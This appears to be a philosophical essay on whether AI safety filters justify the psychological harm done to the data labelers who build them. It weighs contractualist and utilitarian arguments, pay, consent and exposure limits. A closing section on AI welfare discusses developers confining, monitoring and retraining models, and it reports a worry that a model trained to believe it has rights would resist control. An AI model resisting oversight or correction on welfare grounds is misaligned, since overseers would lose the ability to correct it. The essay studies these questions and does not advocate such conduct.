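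The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. Suppose the developer drew its 200 labelers by lot from its 10 million users. Each user would have a one in 50,000 chance of being drawn. On average, each would lose 20 seconds of healthy life to the labeling and gain about five minutes from the filter, so everyone would have a reason to agree to the lottery. But in practice, developers often hire labelers through contractors in places where labor is cheap, and most of the users who benefit have no chance of being asked to do the work.

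### Why one person's gain may not make up for another's loss

A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for years of better health, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, applies this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons objection. It applies here because a labeler with PTSD does not receive the health benefits that users do.

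Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on a strict version of the view that harms to different people don't add up. Lewis points out that if two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody feels twice the pain. That is true, but it doesn't follow that numbers never matter. Nobody dies twice when two people drown, yet most of us would rescue two strangers before one.

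T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a more precise objection. Scanlon holds that an act is right only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, the idea behind PRAISE. People may reject a principle because of its effects on them, but not because it lowers total well-being. In one of his examples, equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

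The labeler's position resembles the technician's if the filter only spares users from unpleasant messages. But with 10 million users, the filter may save some from serious depression or suicide. Those users' complaints would then be as strong as the labeler's. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, although other philosophers dispute his argument for this.

An assessor could apply the idea by counting only benefits to users that are serious enough to compare with a labeler's illness. Suppose that 95 of the 100 DALYs the filter averts are brief distress spread over millions of people, and the other 5 are serious illness. The filter easily passes an ordinary net test, but it fails if the assessor counts only serious illness, because the labelers lose 6.2 DALYs and users gain only 5. The assessor would therefore need to know how the benefit is distributed as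 well as its total.

### Judging the risk or the outcome

When a developer hires labelers, nobody knows which of them will fall ill. A labeler could object to the illness itself or only to the chance of it, and which objection we count can reverse the conclusion about whether protecting many people offsets the harm to a few.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging the chance, which philosophers call the ex ante approach. Rüger describes one of his examples. A virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of these vaccines:

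- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for 1,000 others, whose names the government knows.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child and vaccine 1 is worth 8. Every parent who cared only about their own child would therefore choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1. Frick does too, even though about 1,000 children will die. He rejects vaccine 3 because it offers the 1,000 named children nothing. The ex post approach instead ranks the vaccines by the worst outcome that any child will suffer, which favors vaccine 1 because some children die under either of the others.

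Frick's justification is harder to apply to labeling because labelers and users are separate groups. The table includes prevented depression as the filter's only benefit and leaves out wages.

| | Labelers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect per person, before anyone falls ill | Loses 11 days of healthy life | Gains 5 minutes of healthy life |
| Typical illness at stake | PTSD for two years | Depression for eight months |
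| Number of people whose illness depends on the decision | 20 | About 600 |

If we judge complaints by each person's chance of harm, a labeler's is about 3,000 times as strong as any user's, so the developer should not make the filter unless it offers labelers something in return. The developer may go ahead if we instead judge complaints by the harm people end up suffering, because the illnesses are roughly comparable and far more users would fall ill without the filter than labelers would from making it.

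Frick accepts a similar result in the case of a trapped miner. A rescue would save the miner from certain death, but the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 others, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner because that miner has the strongest individual claim. If the money could instead protect 1,000 others, it would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his principle goes too far in still favoring the rescue. He would supplement it by considering the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can turn to other principles whenever they dislike its answer.

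Rüger's main criticism is that, under Frick's principle, the right choice can depend on whether you know who would die. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them with extra-heavy glass. You must let him either shoot the person in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with a disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save that person under Frick's principle. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under the same principle you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger finds it hard to believe that painting the boxes could make it right to let that person die.

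I find this persuasive, and it weakens the lottery defense of labeling. Choosing labelers by lottery would share the risk fairly, but about 20 people would still fall ill. A developer could also make its project look better by avoiding information, such as by not asking which applicants have a history of trauma.

According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), basing objections on actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but basing them only on expected outcomes may lead back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. For labeling, a developer would then have a duty to lower everyone's risk beforehand and a further duty to those who fall ill.

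Airbags raise the same problem in a real policy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sudden Impact*, an undated article from an American free-market group, opposed the law requiring airbags even though they saved about two dozen lives for each person they killed. The deaths were concentrated among children, old and frail people, and short drivers, so the law made one identifiable group safer by putting another at greater risk. The article goes too far in concluding that the law was unacceptable, since repealing it would have led to many more deaths. American regulators instead allowed less forceful airbags, and off switches for people at special risk. When the people at risk are an identifiable group, they can often be protected without giving up the safety measure.

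### Who takes the risk and who decides

Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) starts by identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. One person can have several of these roles, and a mountaineer has all three. A labeler for a chatbot filter is exposed, benefits mainly through wages and decides very little, while the developer decides and benefits without reading the text being labeled. The method treats some combinations of roles as warning signs that call for closer study of fairness, rights and power.

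He has also proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Driving arguably qualifies, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from a society with cars. Labeling would qualify more easily if labelers had good pay, health care, and a say in how the work is done.

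A right against every risk would forbid almost everything, so some risks must be exempt. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that nobody has found a credible way to derive a probability below which such a right no longer applies. It also describes setting an acceptable probability without considering the benefits as implausible. Defenders of separate limits therefore have to weigh risks against benefits to some extent, but they can do this once, when they set the limit, instead of letting each developer do it again.

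### Consent, pay and the lack of alternatives

Consent can make a large moral difference. A cut that is permissible when a surgeon has the patient's consent would be an assault without it. But labelers recruited for call center work have not consented to read about child abuse, and signing a contract on the first day hardly changes that if they have already left another job.

Even an honest employer can't tell labelers how likely the work is to make them ill. But if it admits this, and gives them the same warning and freedom to stop that research subjects get, their consent matters morally. They have then partly chosen the risk themselves, which makes the objection that the developer imposed it on them much weaker.

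Fair pay answers the separateness objection more directly, because the labeler then receives a benefit as well as a burden. The average labeler in the worked account loses 11 days of healthy life. If a year of healthy life is worth $50,000, that loss comes to about $1,560, or $4.70 an hour over 37 nine-hour shifts, the probable length of OpenAI's project. The labelers in Nairobi took home less than half that amount per hour as their entire pay.

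The premium would compensate labelers only on average. Someone who falls ill loses about ten times the premium, roughly $15,600 at the same rate, so fair pay would also have to include insurance or a guarantee of treatment. A developer might argue for a lower figure in a poorer country, where people accept less money for a given risk. That reasoning makes it cheaper to injure poor people, a problem that measuring the harm in DALYs instead of dollars avoids.

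A lack of good alternatives makes a worker's consent less free, but it also means that she may lose a great deal if the job disappears. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the resulting puzzle the nonworseness claim. If a worker prefers a badly paid job to no job, it is hard to see how offering her the job could be worse than ignoring her. Yet many people think a company that exploits workers acts worse than one that never hires them.

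The puzzle is less troubling for a developer that could easily offer better terms, such as shorter shifts and real counseling, because it has options besides a harmful job and no job. Workers' desperation explains why the developer can get away with not offering those terms. It is therefore a poor defense of leaving the work as it is, and a reason to improve the work before withdrawing it.

At one extreme, a well-paid red-teamer with health insurance picks her own topics and can stop whenever she likes. If she still becomes ill, she has a claim to treatment, but it would be odd to say that making users safer violated her rights. At the other extreme, a labeler was misled by a recruiter, earns $1.50 an hour, and will lose his work permit if he leaves. None of the usual defenses apply to him, so only the size of the benefit to users could justify the harm.

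### Means and side effects

Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. On this view, bombing civilians to frighten a government into surrender is worse than bombing a weapons factory and foreseeing that some people nearby will die.

Building a filter requires people to read abusive text, but the filter would work just as well, and probably better, if every labeler stayed healthy. Their illness is therefore a side effect of the work, not a means of building the filter. If a developer instead measured labelers' distress and trained the filter to block whatever upset them most, their suffering would be a means, because it would supply the data.

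The distinction between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect helps the developer less than it may seem to. Even those who accept it usually require that a side effect be proportionate to the benefit and not reasonably avoidable. Because the filter would work even if nobody became ill, the developer has no excuse for failing to prevent illness when it could do so cheaply. The distinction matters more in deciding whether a limit on harm should ever allow exceptions. If nobody may use suffering as a means, a larger benefit won't justify doing so, but a large enough benefit might justify a side effect that no precaution could prevent.

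### When the benefit is preventing a catastrophe

When a safety measure is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the benefit credited to it can exceed almost any harm to workers. The table shows how far a measure would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe to offset the labeling harm in the worked account, using both the original estimate of that harm and the implausibly high one of 790 DALYs. It assumes that each person who dies loses 30 years of healthy life.

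| Deaths in the catastrophe | Reduction needed to offset 6.2 DALYs | Reduction needed to offset 790 DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 38 |
| 1 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 38,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 39 billion | 1 in 300 million |

The net test is still hard to pass for an accident that kills 1,000 people. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly chance of an event at least that deadly must stay below one in ten million. If the event would kill exactly 1,000, eliminating the remaining risk would save at most 0.003 DALYs a year, so offsetting 6.2 DALYs of harm from labeling would take about 2,000 years.

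The test excludes almost nothing when the risk is human extinction. A developer that credits a measure with lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would claim a benefit of 240,000 DALYs. That would offset PTSD in about 770,000 labelers, and counting future generations would raise that number much further.

Some people regard this as the correct result. A reduction of one in a million is equivalent to preventing 8,000 expected deaths, and few of us would let 8,000 people die to spare others a treatable illness. They would say that if the conclusion sounds absurd, it is because we doubt the probability or find it hard to imagine so many deaths.

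Others see it as a reason for separate limits, such as a limit on hours of exposure, which doesn't depend on the estimated probability. Doubt about that estimate is a large part of their case. No test could confirm that a set of labels lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million rather than one in a trillion, and the developer that supplies the estimate wants the project approved. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that experts are wrong. When the estimated probability is very small, that possibility can matter more than the estimate itself.

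The net test is also less permissive if the assessor applies it properly, by comparing different ways of producing the same safety measure. Suppose a developer can make the same labels with or without shorter shifts and health checks. Both versions lower the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, so they differ only in how much illness they cause among the labelers. The test would then require the precautions, which saved 4.1 DALYs in the earlier example.

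The developer can still bring the measure's huge benefit back into the comparison by citing urgency. If the measure prevents 240,000 DALYs a year, delaying it by nine minutes causes as much harm as the precautions prevent. This reasoning would rule out almost any protection that takes time, including a conversation with labelers about what they will be reading. I think this is the strongest argument for fixing limits in advance. A developer that knows the limits from the start can plan for them, so they need not delay anything.

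### Limits first, then the net test

A combined rule would apply the net test only to projects that keep every worker within a separate limit. Radiation protection already works roughly this way. Under its international principles, a use of radiation must do more good than harm, operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and individual workers have dose limits that apply however useful the work is.

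For labeling, suppose the limit is an average loss of five days of healthy life per worker. The project in the worked account fails because its average loss is 11 days. If precautions prevent 13 of the 20 illnesses, the average loss falls to four days and the project meets the limit. Its total harm is then 2.2 DALYs, so the project passes the net test if the filter prevents 100 DALYs among users but fails if the filter prevents only 1. In practice, a regulator would have to set the limit in terms an inspector can check, such as hours of violent text per day.

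One of the rule's weak points is that the limit would be hard to set. Researchers don't know how illness rises with exposure, so any figure would be partly a guess, and employers would press for a high one. The usual radiation limits allow workers 20 times the average yearly dose allowed to the public. *Ethical problems in radiation protection* (2001), published by Sweden's radiation authority, urges more caution about such lenient standards for workers and more attention to equity and consent. Regulators could likewise set too lenient a limit for labelers if they assume that labelers have accepted the danger in return for pay.

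A limit per person also doesn't restrict the number of people. A project that employed 200,000 labelers for four days each would meet the limit and make 7,000 people ill. It would normally fail the net test, but not if the developer claims to be preventing extinction. Regulators could also cap the total, but they would need a reason for choosing a particular cap.

The first step works poorly for carbon emissions because each person's share of the harm is too small to reach an individual limit. The net test or a cap on total emissions works better.

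The hardest question is whether the limit should have exceptions. Frick's concession about the mine suggests that it should, because at some point the loss of life becomes too great to ignore. But an exception for emergencies would give every developer a reason to claim one. A regulator could require independent evidence that the danger is near and that no slower method would work, and accept only informed volunteers who are guaranteed treatment. These conditions would prevent a developer from approving its own exception, though applying them would still require judgment.

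### AI systems as possible bearers of process harm

Some philosophers think that safety work could harm the AI systems it is meant to make safe. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests and alter their goals, all of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to a human or an animal. They conclude that protecting people from AI systems is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI systems that might have interests of their own. *AI Welfare Risks* argues more specifically that near-future systems may have welfare and that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behavior could harm them.

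Developers disagree about whether to take seriously the possibility that AI models are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude is one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behavior toward its models, which took effect on November 12. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, not to ordinary frustration or model testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that research is also exempt.

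The exemption excludes most possible process harm from the rule. For example, a red-teamer who threatens a model for hours to see whether it will break its rules has an obvious purpose. If the model could suffer, that purpose might justify the harm but would not eliminate it. An ethics board would at least ask whether the test needed to be so long.

In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI systems have welfare to protect. He argues that they are not conscious and that consciousness probably depends on biology. He calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses the same uncertainty. He also fears that a system trained to think it has rights would be much harder to control. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's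 Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt comparable protections.

Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence when its developer trained it to make them. That doesn't show the model has no experiences, and his biological argument relies on a science of consciousness that he calls unsettled. His point about control is an objection to telling models they may have interests, but an assessor could record a possible harm without mentioning it in the training data.

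Nobody can yet credibly estimate how much AI models suffer in testing and training, if they suffer at all. A developer runs so many tests and training episodes that even a tiny chance of suffering in each could add up to more harm than the labelers' illness, but there may also be no suffering. An assessor would do better to list the harm as unknown than to add a made-up figure to the labelers' DALYs. The developer could still drop long, abusive tests that produce no new information, which would also spare the red-teamers who run them.
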